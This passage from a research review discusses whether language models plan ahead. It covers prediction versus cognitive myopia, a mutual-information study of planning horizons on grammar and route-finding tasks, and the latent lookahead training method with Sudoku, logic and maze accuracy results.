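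None of this contradicts prediction myopia, because their definition only counts features that change the *next* token, so every plan it detects also helps with the present prediction. The "1" helps the model choose the comma, and "accountant" helps it choose "an". A model with perfectly myopic training could learn both. These plans are evidence only against cognitive myopia. The rhyme in Claude is a better candidate for pre-caching, because the last word of a line is usually little help in predicting the first. But nobody has trained a myopic version of Claude to see whether it would still represent "rabbit" at the line break.

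### How far ahead the computation reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure a planning horizon without deciding in advance which words to look for. They trained a network to compress a model's activations into a small set of codes. One code, A, summarises everything the model computed while reading the prompt, and another, B, summarises its state just before it writes a particular later token. The mutual information between the two is

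I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The value is zero if knowing one code does not help predict the other. The researchers divided each value by the largest one in the same experiment and compared only these relative values because the absolute numbers depend on the compression. They warn against treating the result as a direct measure of planning.

Researchers trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-3 model on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued strings that followed an invented grammar. Mutual information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that by the tenth token after it. In the second, the prompt listed the connections in a small network of places, and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In this task, the information did not fade steadily. On short routes with two intermediate places, the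 model's representation of the prompt contained more information about the second place than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might.

Each prompt also had two correct routes and a decoy that didn't solve the problem. When the model wrote one correct route, its earlier activations still contained information about the other. On short routes, these activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy, and on longer ones 1.45 times as much. The model solved 92% of the short problems and 60% of the longer ones. Here the model seems to keep an alternative it never uses, which is relevant to what happens to knowledge that a task doesn't need.

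The horizon therefore depends on the task. Generating a sentence in an artificial grammar takes little planning, but the first step of a route is a guess unless the model has computed something about the rest. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe the route-finding models as non-myopic, but these results again concern cognitive myopia. Knowing the whole route helps to predict its first step, so prediction-myopic training might have led to the same behaviour. Mutual information is also only a statistical association, so without an intervention it can't show that the model used what it had computed about later steps.

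### Training look-ahead explicitly

When a task demands foresight, developers can train a model for it directly. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Apple called latent lookahead. At chosen points in a text, before writing a token, the model feeds its last vector back in as the next input and repeats this several times without choosing any words. Training compares the resulting vectors with the tokens that actually come next, so the vector three steps ahead, for example, has to predict the third token. The vectors can also attend to each other in both directions, which lets the model revise its prediction of the next token based on later ones.

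Sudoku shows why this could help. An empty cell may seem to allow either a 1 or a 3, until one notices that a later cell in the same row can only hold a 3. An ordinary model that fills the grid from left to right has to choose the earlier cell's number in a single pass through the network. The table compares the accuracy of a model trained to look ahead with that of an ordinary model and that of a model given the same number of extra tokens but no such training.

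| Task | Ordinary training | Extra tokens only | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Logic questions (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The middle column shows that extra positions explain some of the gain on small Sudokus but none of it on large ones. This control is imperfect because latent lookahead also makes the model compute its extra vectors one after another, which gives it more steps to solve the problem. The improvement on mazes is small.

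Latent lookahead trains a position to predict later tokens as well as the next one. This is the opposite of the myopic training Wu and colleagues used, which removes the credit a position gets for helping with later tokens. The method's large improvement over ordinary training on large Sudokus suggests that the ordinary incentive to pre-cache, although real, is often too weak to produce the foresight a hard problem needs.

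### Plans and consequences

None of these experiments tests whether a model has preferences about the effects of its outputs. In the work on the myopia gap and latent lookahead, the text is fixed during training, so an output can't change what comes after it. In the rhyme and code experiments, the models write their own text, and a plan for "rabbit" shapes the words leading up to it. But people who write couplets also choose their words to reach a rhyme, so a model that only predicts what they would write needs the same plan. It can carry out that plan without any preference for a finished couplet.

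To separate the two, researchers would need a case where imitating people leads to a bad result, such as a first line ending in a word that poets often use but that the model usually fails to rhyme. A model that chooses words without regard to their consequences would keep using that word.
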